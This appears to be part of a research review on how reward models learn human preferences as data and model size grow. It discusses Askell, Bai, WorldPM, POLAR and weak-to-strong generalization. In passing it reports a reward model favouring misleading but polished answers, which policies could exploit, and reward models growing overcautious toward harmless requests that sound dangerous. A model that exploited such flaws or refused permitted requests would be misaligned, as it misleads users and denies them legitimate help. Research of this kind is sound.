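*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest thing to a test of preferences and capabilities under the same conditions. Askell and colleagues trained a family of seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in two ways on the same tasks. One was preference modelling, the usual method of training a reward model on pairs of answers. The other was imitation learning, in which the model received only the good answer from each pair and learned to produce it. To use an imitator as a judge, they checked which answer it gave the higher average log-probability per token.

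The comparison covered nine datasets, some about human preferences or morality and some about ordinary skills. Preference modelling was much more accurate on three, and its advantage often grew with model size. On the other six, the two methods performed about equally well.

| | Answers that vary in quality | Answers that are right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences and values | Quality of summaries; how pleasant a situation is | Four sets of moral judgements |
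| Skills | Choosing the most sensible continuation of an event | Whether code passes its tests; completing a passage |
| Result | Preference modelling much better | About equal |

Askell and colleagues attributed the difference to how answers are graded. When answers vary in quality, a model that learns by imitation must either train on only the best ones, which wastes data, or also learn to copy mediocre ones. It doesn't face this problem when answers are simply right or wrong.

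The results for common sense about events resembled those for preferences between summaries, and the results for most of the moral judgements resembled those for code, so the tasks did not split into values and skills. This is some evidence against the idea that values are an unusual kind of training target. It is limited because the experiment measured the advantage of one training method over another, and a value could be much harder to learn than a skill and still show the same advantage.

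#### Learning from forum votes

Because good human comparisons are expensive, Askell and colleagues added a stage of training on judgements that people had already made online. They collected 5.8 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and used votes to decide which of each pair was better. Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia passages before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned the models on small datasets for other tasks, such as judging summaries.

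With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, the extra stage significantly improved accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but it did not appear to help smaller ones. The benefit was smaller with 5,000 pairs. Judgements that are easy to collect in one setting can therefore replace some that are harder to collect in another, at least for large models. Wang and colleagues later extended this approach with their fifteen million forum pairs.

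However, training on the votes with the preference loss alone usually gave worse results than skipping this stage. The stage helped only when the models were also trained to predict the text of the better answer. Askell and colleagues suspected that without this the models learned superficial features, such as length.

They also converted the rankings into separate "good" and "bad" labels, which raised later accuracy by about 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They suggested that a model that has learned one community's ranking must partly unlearn it before it can learn another. To test this, they invented a ranking of 676 symbols, trained models on scrambled versions of it, and then trained them on the original. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more data the models needed to learn the original. After heavy scrambling, they learned more slowly than a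 model with no earlier training. More preference data can therefore be harmful if it comes from people who want something different.

The loss on forum votes fell as the models grew, but the 52-billion-parameter model did worse than the trend predicted. Askell and colleagues suggested that the data might have run short, the votes might be too random to predict any better, or they might have chosen poor training settings. In a scaling law, a data shortage is a bottleneck in the data term, while randomness in the votes sets the floor E. Either can flatten the curve, so a single curve isn't enough to tell them apart.

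### Dialogue and a formula for accuracy

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, moved on to open-ended conversation. Crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate task they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The reward models came in the same seven sizes as before and had the same training on forum votes. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy roughly followed

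accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / (8·10^4)),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons should therefore be right about 72% of the time.

Bai and colleagues did not state the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere in the paper they give log(64) as about 4.2 and log(10)/400 as about 1/174, which are correct only for natural logarithms. If the logarithm here is also natural, ten times more data adds 0.015 × 2.303, or about 3.5 percentage points, and doubling the data adds about 1.0. With base-ten logarithms, the gains would be only 1.5 and 0.45 points.

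The gain of 1.0 point per doubling of data is close to the 1.1 that Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries, but doubling the parameters adds only about 0.5 points according to the formula, compared with 1.8 for summaries. The two projects differed in their tasks, annotators and earlier training, so the cause of this difference is hard to identify.

The formula describes the range Bai and colleagues tested and shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond it. It predicts that a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 17 million comparisons to reach 80% accuracy by adding data alone, and with enough data it would predict an accuracy above 100%. When Bai and colleagues trained their models on OpenAI's summary comparisons instead, no simple formula fitted the learning curves, which changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They wondered whether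 this was because a model with about 6 billion parameters had written the summaries.

Bai and colleagues nevertheless reached a conclusion much like Millidge's, describing aligned behaviour as "just another capability", one that large models learn alongside the rest. Training with human feedback lowered small models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. This shows that the two kinds of training are compatible in large models, but not that preferences and skills improve at the same rate, because nobody had fitted the same formula to a skill learned from the same number of labelled pairs.

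On a set of comparisons written by researchers, their best reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time, above the 75% that another group had reported for the average person. But in each of its three most confident mistakes, it scored a thorough, well-written and misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

Later work showed that these early models had not reached their limit. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reports that reward-model accuracy was still rising with both data and model size. According to a later comparison of datasets, Meta had used 2.9 million examples. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) also found that larger and more diverse datasets improved reward models. However, it concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback as a whole scales less efficiently than pretraining, and that larger reward models brought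 only modest gains when used to train a policy. This supports the view that learned utility functions scale worse than general capabilities, but difficulties in training the policy could produce the same result even if the reward model itself scaled well.

### The noise ceiling

A gain of one point per doubling looks less disappointing given the errors in the test labels. If 20% of the labels name the worse answer, and these errors are unrelated to the judge's own, a perfect judge would score only 80%, a limit called the noise ceiling.

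A judge who is right 90% of the time agrees with the label in two cases. Either both are right, with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or both are wrong, with probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The measured accuracy is therefore 74%. For a judge who is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.76 + 0.01, or 77%. In general,

measured accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q,

where a is the judge's true accuracy and q is the share of flipped labels.

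| True accuracy | Measured accuracy with 20% of labels flipped |
|---|---|
| 70% | 62% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 100% | 80% |

With this much noise, each point of real improvement adds only 0.6 points to the measured score, so a reward model can learn a good deal while its score rises slowly. Improving real accuracy from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes but raises the score by only 3 points. A measured gain of 1.1 points per doubling would correspond to a real gain of about 1.8.

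Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of the real noise level. If two people make independent errors at the same rate q, they agree with probability (1 − q)² + q². The 72% agreement on summaries then implies an error rate of about 17% and a ceiling of about 83%.

Stiennon and colleagues' data are consistent with this estimate. If each annotator errs 17% of the time, the majority verdict of three should be right about 92% of the time and should agree with a researcher, who also makes errors, about 78% of the time. Measured agreement was 77%, compared with 72% for a single annotator. Much of the disagreement over summaries thus behaved like random error, which developers can reduce by collecting several labels for each pair. OpenAI usually collected only one, in order to cover more pairs.

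For dialogue, the ceiling may have been lower still. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which by the same method implies a ceiling of about 75%, barely above the 72% in the formula. This estimate is much rougher, because it comes from a sample of about 320 pairs that were probably harder than average, and because crowdworkers may share habits that researchers don't. A reward model could learn those habits and score above 75% without getting closer to what the researchers wanted.

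The ceiling on reward-model accuracy can also change with how similar the two answers are. *Llama 2* reports that reward-model accuracy and human agreement were both higher when the answers were more distinct. In the summary project, agreement ranged from about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest pairs to about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained policy. As policies improve and their answers become more alike, a reward model's accuracy may stall because the test has become harder.

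Annotators sometimes disagree because they want different things from an answer, not because one of them made an error. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that the gap between reward models' scores for two answers was about as large when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. This was true even when the models were trained on every annotator's label instead of a single combined label. Averaging more labels would make the majority view on disputed pairs clearer, but a single score would still leave out the minority view.

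### Is there too little data?

If a shortage of comparisons were the main problem, adding more should help almost everywhere. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this on four public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, the conversations collected by Bai and colleagues. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on different amounts of each dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

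On the matching tests, more data usually helped, although larger models gained less from each doubling. The biggest gains came from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where a doubling added between 2.4% and 4.7%. With HH-RLHF, 10% to 25% of the data was enough to reach more than 95% of the accuracy from the full set. That is about what the 2022 formula predicts, with accuracy still rising by about a point per doubling. If the full set gives 72%, a tenth of it should give about 68.5%, which is 95% of 72%, so reaching 95% with a fraction of the data doesn't show that a dataset is saturated.

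On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The source of the data mattered more than the amount. SafeRLHF was best for safety, HH-RLHF for reasoning and UltraFeedback for chat. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

Shen and colleagues also flipped 30% of the training labels at random. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model kept more than 90% of its best accuracy. Random flips make a model less confident, but they tend not to change which answer it scores higher. In the worst case, though, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 79% of its best accuracy. If its best was 70%, it would have fallen to 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

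These results suggest that a shortage of comparisons is not the full explanation. A model trained on 140,000 conversations that does badly on safety lacks examples about safety, and more conversations of the same kind won't supply them. The model still lacks what Millidge called utility data, but the gap is in coverage rather than quantity. The results also don't show that preferences transfer worse than skills, because Shen and colleagues did not measure how well skills transfer.

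Label quality is also part of the shortage. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to their training data in 2025, their model did not improve, but adding checked pairs kept improving it. Reversing the labels on pairs that their checks had rejected brought further gains, so many of those labels were probably wrong.

A smaller experiment started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators checked additional pairs seeing only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they had guidelines, search engines and other tools. Some of the benchmarks test factual or mathematical correctness, where such tools help directly, so the benefit for matters of taste may be smaller. Even so, a developer with millions of cheap comparisons can still be short of preference data if few of them are careful judgements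 about the right situations.

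## WorldPM and its fifteen million preference pairs

When careful judgements are scarce, a developer can try to use a very large number of rough ones instead. In 2025 Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, did this with WorldPM, a family of reward models trained on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange. Askell and colleagues had used votes from the same site in 2021, mainly to reduce the number of comparisons they needed later. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether reward models would keep improving with more data and parameters, as language models do.

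### From votes to comparisons

Each pair consists of two replies to the same question. The preferred reply is the one with the higher score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted the reply. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with small and large score gaps, and the small gaps worked about as well. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was 70.3% for gaps of one or two votes and 70.7% for gaps of eleven or more.

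The WorldPM team chose StackExchange after training a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. The StackExchange model did best on every benchmark. A model trained only on votes from the site's mathematics board predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer about as well as one trained on votes from the whole site (62.9% against 62.8%). Much of what the models learned from the votes therefore did not depend on the subject under discussion.

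The main experiment used Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The pairs contain about 30 billion tokens, and each model trained on each pair only once, so a falling training loss could not come from memorising repeated examples. The largest model's loss fell gradually, apart from a sudden drop after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues took the drop to mean that the model had begun to represent preferences in a more general way, but one drop in one run is weak evidence for that.

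### Three patterns

Wang and colleagues tested how far this learning generalised by measuring Bradley–Terry loss on twelve sets of comparisons from other sources. They classified these tests as adversarial, objective or subjective.

In the adversarial tests, the rejected answer reads well but contains a factual error, doesn't address the question or leaves something out. At every model size, loss on all three tests fell as a power law with more data. Bai and colleagues' best reward model had made its most confident mistakes on answers of this kind, so the result suggests more data can reduce a weakness that policies are likely to exploit.

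The six objective tests cover code, mathematics, factual knowledge and following precise instructions, and the right answer is determined by an answer key or a program. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, including a set of graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six.

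The labels for the subjective tests came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers; from trained annotators who rated answers for the HelpSteer2 dataset; and from the language model GPT-4. As the training data grew, loss on these tests soon levelled off or began to rise, whatever the size of the model. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

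This comes close to the comparison that earlier experiments lacked. A reward model needs a capability to prefer the right solution to a mathematics problem, because it has to identify which solution is right. The same networks, trained on the same votes and scored by the same formula, kept getting better at judging correctness while their agreement with people's tastes stopped improving. Taken at face value, this is the strongest evidence so far against Millidge's expectation.

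But the two kinds of test differed in how close they were to the training data. StackExchange questions are mostly technical, so voters have good reason to reward correct answers. Chatbot users ask for many other things and may value different qualities. The models also kept getting better at predicting held-out StackExchange votes as data and model size grew, even though their agreement with other people stalled.

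Results on safety tests were more mixed. On one test of harmlessness, loss fell for the smallest model, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. On another benchmark, the models remained good at judging answers to harmful requests, but late in training they did worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about weapons in a video game. This change, which Wang and colleagues describe as growing caution, may explain the results on the first test.

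### Style control

Their main explanation for the subjective result is that many annotators like long, heavily formatted answers, and that WorldPM relies less on length and formatting as it trains. To examine this, they split the held-out forum pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter reply. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer reply had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. A rule that always chose the longer reply would have scored 100% and 0%, so the model was already using other information. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly constant, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, by about the same amount with each doubling of the data.

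Forum voters tend to prefer longer replies, but the models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the votes did. This gap shrank as the models grew and were trained on more data. A model that becomes less biased towards length in this way can score lower on a test whose annotators favour longer replies.

Wang and colleagues corrected for this with style control, a method borrowed from Chatbot Arena. It replaces the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with

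R = αD + βZ.

Here D is the reward model's score for one answer minus its score for the other, and Z is the difference in style, measured by length and by the number of lists, headings and bold passages. Each of these features has its own weight in β. The researchers fitted α and β separately to each test's labels.

In a simplified version where length is the only style feature, suppose an annotator preferred a 600-word itinerary to a 200-word one, and the reward model scored the short one 1 point higher. D is then −1. With α equal to 1 and no style term, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 0.27. The difference in length divided by the total length is 400/800, or 0.5. If β is 3, because annotators in this test usually choose longer answers, R becomes −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and the probability rises to 0.62. The style term accounts for the annotators' preference for longer answers,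 so the test no longer penalises the reward model for lacking that preference.

Style control made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with training and model size. With it, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where the largest model was still slightly worse. Style control therefore recovered most of the expected benefit of a larger model but none of the expected benefit of more data, which Wang and colleagues leave as an open question. It barely changed the results on HelpSteer2, so length and formatting can't explain the plateau there.

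A further experiment shows that the benefit of more training data depends heavily on the judge's standard. Wang and colleagues used WorldPM to select the best of 256 answers from a small language model, and AI judges assessed the selected answers on two benchmarks. With the largest WorldPM model, results on AlpacaEval peaked after only 0.6 million training pairs, while results on Arena-Hard improved until 10 million. The Arena-Hard judge is instructed to value conciseness, while the AlpacaEval judge is instructed only to decide which answer is best from a human perspective. AlpacaEval scores closely followed answer length unless the researchers corrected for it.

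### What the forum votes added to later training

A reward model can learn something useful from forum votes without yet applying the standard that another group of annotators uses. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on three existing preference datasets, with and without first training them on the forum votes. The table shows the style-controlled accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model.

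| Comparisons used for fine-tuning | Forum stage | Correct mathematics (PPE) | Correct code (RM-Bench) | Human choices (Chatbot Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | No | 69.9% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 7,000 | Yes | 77.2% | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| 100,000 | No | 72.8% | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| 100,000 | Yes | 78.2% | 70.2% | 66.9% |
| 800,000 | No | 79.4% | 72.2% | 68.1% |
| 800,000 | Yes | 83.0% | 73.5% | 68.9% |

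The forum stage helped most when few comparisons followed it. A model trained with this stage and 7,000 comparisons beat one trained on 100,000 comparisons without it on all three measures, though it did not match one trained on 800,000. The datasets also differ in who labelled them and how carefully, so these figures don't show exactly how many votes could replace a paid label.

The gains on human choices were small, at most 1.9 points, compared with up to 8.5 for code. Still, they show that the forum stage had taught the model something relevant to subjective judgement, even though its direct results on such tests had stopped improving. Fine-tuning on a few thousand comparisons was enough for the model to make some use of it. We would expect this from the pointer argument, since fine-tuning only has to select among features the model already has. The forum stage did not consistently improve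 the largest model's results on safety tests.

### Pretraining reward models without votes

Votes are cheaper than paid labels, but their supply is limited. Two later projects tried to remove that limit by training reward models on comparisons that don't require human judgment.

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, started from the observation that language models can write as many answers as a developer wants. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model on sets of three answers to the same prompt, two from one language model and the third from another. The reward model learns to give a higher score to the pair from the same language model than to a mixed pair. A short stage of training on human rankings then adapts it to human preferences. In use, the reward model compares a new answer with a reference answer known to be good.

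Across five POLAR models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, loss followed a clear scaling law. It was close to 0.9·N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of N lowered it by about 2.9%. But this loss measures how well the models recognise a common author. On human preferences, the versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well, so the law doesn't show that preference learning scales in the same way.

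Dou and colleagues also report that the larger version beat a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. POLAR had an advantage because it received the top-ranked answer as a reference when choosing between the second and third. The other reward models could receive the reference in their prompt, but they had not been trained to use one. POLAR's accuracy on these tests remained competitive without the pretraining, so the references and human rankings may account for much of the lead. Pretraining mattered more when the scores were used to train a policy. Pretraining the smaller reward model raised the policy's average on 20 benchmarks from 59.5 to 62.6, but most of these benchmarks measure capabilities such as coding and mathematics.

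In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut passages from web pages about mathematics in two and trained reward models to score each passage's true continuation above continuations from other passages. With just 11 million tokens, their best set-up gained 16.1 points on the mathematics part of the benchmark RewardBench 2 and 5.4 on safety, compared with the same model before this training. Because all the text was about mathematics, the smaller gain on safety is not evidence that safety is harder to learn. The method still did much worse than training on judged comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.0% on the whole benchmark, while an 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on their 26 million curated pairs scored 78.2%.

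*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) extends the idea to images, using altered captions as the rejected answers, and notes that the choice of pairs determines which reward the model learns. This limits how far automatic comparisons can make up for a shortage of utility data, because a program can easily produce a passage that doesn't follow from the text before it or a caption that doesn't fit its image, but has no similar method for producing an itinerary that a tired family would regret.

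### Noise, conflict or a limit on learning

WorldPM's plateau on subjective evaluations could come from errors in the labels, from groups of people wanting different things, or from a real limit on how well networks learn values. Only the last would be strong evidence against Millidge's claim.

#### Errors in the labels

Some of the test labels are wrong. In one Chatbot Arena pair, a user asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. It need not, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The user preferred an answer that claimed to prove the statement over one that gave this counterexample. WorldPM scored the correct answer 2.60 points higher, so its loss on the pair was 2.67. A model that scored both answers equally would have had a loss of 0.69.

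Errors like this limit how accurate a reward model can appear, and they can also make loss rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a reward model agrees with 70% of the labels and its score gap is always 1. Its average loss is 0.7 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 1.31, or about 0.61. If the gap grows to 3 as the model becomes more confident, the average becomes 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 3.05, or about 0.95. This may explain some of the rising curves, but it can't explain the whole plateau. Style control also refits α, which scales overconfident scores back down, and more data still brought no improvement.

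Errors in the forum votes seem to matter less. When Wang and colleagues used two strong reward models to filter out suspect pairs, accuracy on the objective part of one benchmark rose from 63.2% to 65.5%, but accuracy on human choices rose only from 63.1% to 63.6%. A model trained only on pairs that one of the filters rejected learned consistent preferences in the opposite direction. This result can't show that the suspect votes reflected genuine preferences, although Wang and colleagues argue that it does. In every rejected pair, the vote contradicted the filter's judgement, so a model trained on those pairs would learn the reverse of the filter's preferences even if the votes had been random.

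#### Conflict between groups

The contrast between AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard suggests that a reward model can move towards one standard and away from another. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a similar flattening across reward models. Seven models that scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on tests of correctness all scored between 60.0% and 68.7% on subjective everyday requests. The paper attributes this narrower range to people splitting roughly 70 to 30 on such requests, and cites 70% to 80% agreement between human annotators.

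In pooled data, a 70 to 30 split in preferences looks the same as a 30% error rate. Knowing who is asking, or in what setting, should help predict preferences if there is a split, but not if the errors are random. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) offers some support for a split. Its method infers an online community's preferences from the kinds of answers the community has accepted. The results matched human preferences well when the method drew on similar contexts, and less well when it pooled all contexts.

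But mixing many people's feedback can also help. In *WildReward* (2026), reward models trained on 186,000 pieces of feedback from real chatbot conversations became stronger when the feedback came from more users. A wider range of users probably helps a model learn the preferences most people share, but it can't determine which side the model should take when people disagree.

#### A limit on learning values

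If networks could not learn subjective preferences beyond a certain point, better data should not help much either. Liu and colleagues provide a check on this by testing reward models of different sizes on the same Chatbot Arena choices that WorldPM did poorly on, and on choosing correct answers from the same benchmark.

| Base model | Agreement with human choices | Choosing the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
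| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 70.6% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77.3% | 83.4% |

As model size increased, agreement with people rose by 5.3 points in the Qwen family and 10.7 in the Llama family, while correctness rose by 6.8 and 16.0. Noise in the human labels could explain much of the difference. If two annotators agree 75% of the time and their errors are independent, each is wrong about 15% of the time, and a measured gain is about 0.7 times the real one. The real gains in agreement would then be about 7.6 and 15.3 points, close to the gains in correctness. This calculation is rough because it borrows an agreement rate from other data and treats every disagreement as an error.

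More data helped too. Adding Liu and colleagues' relabelled pairs to the training set of the larger Llama model raised its agreement with people from 77.3% to 79.8% and its correctness from 83.4% to 87.2%. The best fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model had reached 68.3% on the human choices without style control. Liu and colleagues drew on more than 40 public collections, some of which may resemble Chatbot Arena conversations more than StackExchange does. Even so, a network could score higher on that test than WorldPM's plateau.

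Models' judgements of research also improve with size when the labels combine many people's choices. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained models to predict the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, and counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders. In the Qwen2.5 family, which WorldPM also used, accuracy rose from 61.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% with 32 billion. On papers published after the training period, it rose from 66.3% to 73.9%. Citations reflect what a community chose to build on, but they are an imperfect measure of scientific value because they also depend on fashion and on how many people work in a field.

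The results for creative writing are less encouraging. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese texts, after an attempt to remove differences in correctness and length. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. The paper says that a model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion. However, the larger model's English scores match those of an unrelated mathematics model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. One generative reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, so a network of modest size could find a pattern in the annotators' choices. Another generative model of the same size scored only 56.8% and 50.3%.

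WorldPM's loss on HelpSteer2 did not fall with more data. This is the hardest case to explain away, because the annotators were trained, their labels were checked, and style control hardly changed the results. The annotators may have had a different standard from StackExchange voters, or their standard may be harder to learn. Finding out would require training on far more labels from the same annotators, but HelpSteer2 has only about 7,000 comparisons.

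## Weak supervision on language tasks, chess and preferences

An experimenter can test what a network learned about a task in pretraining by training it on poor labels. If the network becomes more accurate than its labels, it has probably drawn on its pretraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran this test at OpenAI on language tasks, chess puzzles and ChatGPT's preference data. They used the same family of models for all three, which makes this an early direct comparison of preferences with capabilities, and the models did worst on preferences.

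Burns and colleagues were preparing for a time when people have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They had no such system to study, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the system.

### How the experiment worked

The models had the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining computation as the smallest. For each task, Burns and colleagues trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of the data with the correct labels. They then used it to label the other half and trained a larger model, the strong student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy, called the strong ceiling, estimates the best the student could do.

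The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 61% and the ceiling model 70%. The student has recovered one of the ten points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 10%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0%, and one that learned as much from weak labels as from correct ones would have 100%. PGR compares a network with what the same network can achieve on the same task, so difficulty alone doesn't give a task a low PGR.

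The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as science, common sense, sentiment and ethics, all converted into yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In the preference task, it had to predict which of two answers an annotator preferred.

On the language tasks, models trained for up to two passes through the data, stopping early where their agreement with weak labels on held-out examples was highest. They trained for five passes on the chess puzzles and one on the preference data, without early stopping.

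### Results on the three kinds of task

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, so even on preferences they did more than copy. How much more depended on the task.

| | Language tasks (median) | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | From near 0% to above 40% | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |
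| Effect of a larger student | PGR rose | PGR fell | No clear improvement |
| Effect of bootstrapping | Small gain | Large gain | No gain |

In bootstrapping, the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. This helped in chess because students learned well from supervisors close to their own size. On preferences, PGR was low even when the supervisor and student were similar in size, so adding intermediate models did not help.

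Another method, the confidence loss, trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 40%, and the student's own answer rounds to "yes" and has a weight of 0.75. The target is then 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.85, so training favours "yes" even though the supervisor's label favours "no". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Burns and colleagues got their best results on preferences with a different method.

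They also found that students trained for too long began to learn their supervisors' mistakes. To measure how much this hurt performance, they checked each student against the correct labels during training and kept the best version, which they call cheating because a real supervisor wouldn't have those labels. Choosing the best version this way raised PGR by about 5 points on preferences and 15 on language tasks. The language runs already used ordinary early stopping, which provided about 5 of those 15 points, so this difference in training explains little of the gap between preferences and language.

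*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a student's improvement over its supervisor has an upper limit, which shrinks as the student's predictions get closer to the supervisor's. The limit applies to classification in general, so it gives no reason to expect values to do worse than skills. But a task could do worse if the supervisor's errors are easy to copy. If a weak reward model favours long answers, for example, a student could quickly pick up that simple mistake. Nobody has shown that this happened with the ChatGPT data, where larger students agreed less with their supervisors, as they did on the other tasks.

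#### Training on the text of the answers

Burns and colleagues got the largest improvement on preferences by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers in the ChatGPT dataset, without telling it which answers people had preferred. PGR rose by 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. Combined with the cheating form of early stopping, this method brought PGR to between 30% and 40%, which is competitive with the ordinary results on language and chess.

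Much of the shortfall on preferences therefore came from weak supervision failing to bring out what the student could already judge. If the networks could not represent these preferences well, training on unlabelled answers should not have helped so much. However, some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the student may have picked up hints about what a good answer looks like. The comparison also favours preferences, which received two forms of help while the other tasks received none. Language tasks trained with the confidence loss were still far ahead.

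### The moral judgements among the language tasks

Four of the 22 language datasets came from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). In three of them, the task is to judge whether an excuse is reasonable, whether a claim about fairness is reasonable, or whether a character shows a certain trait. In the fourth, it is to judge which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it. These are value judgements, but in this comparison they are grouped with capabilities. If results on them were as good as on the other language tasks, the low PGR on ChatGPT preferences could not be due simply to the preferences being about values.

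Burns and colleagues hid the dataset names in their plots, so their results for ETHICS can't be separated from the rest. EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. PGR was positive on 21 datasets. On four others, including three from ETHICS, the supervisor, student and ceiling model all scored nearly perfectly, so there was no gap to recover.

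These scores are suspiciously high for a small model. The reformatted data may have given the answers away, in which case the scores don't show that moral judgements are very easy to learn. In 2020, average performance on the harder ETHICS questions was below 50%, although the scoring was stricter and often required a model to get a whole group of related questions right. The fourth dataset with near-perfect scores was OpenBookQA, whose science questions should also challenge a model of that size.

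*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports a later experiment that separates the kinds of moral judgement and uses a method without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* to find out what pretrained models know. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other. If the model has a clear concept of a reasonable excuse, for example, labels that follow this concept will be easier to predict from one another than arbitrary ones.

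With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised accuracy on everyday moral verdicts to 86%, from 65% when simply asking the model. Accuracy rose from about 58% to 80% on questions about duty and fairness, but only from 52% to 60% on the pleasantness comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter model reached 82% on those comparisons and 94% on duty and fairness. On most of the tasks, a model fine-tuned on its own labels matched one fine-tuned on human labels.

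Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. That explanation doesn't fit well, since the task concerns how pleasant a situation is for one person. A simpler difference is that the other tasks require a verdict, while this one requires judging which of two situations has more of some quality. Askell and colleagues had found a similar split when comparing preference modelling with imitation.

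The tasks in the experiment by Burns and colleagues differ in the same way. In most of their language tasks, the model judges whether a single answer is right, while a preference label records which of two answers is better, and both may be acceptable. Their comparison of capabilities with preferences is therefore also partly a comparison of right-or-wrong judgements with judgements of degree. An experiment that included judgements of degree about ordinary skills, such as which of two correct programs is faster, would help to separate these two differences.

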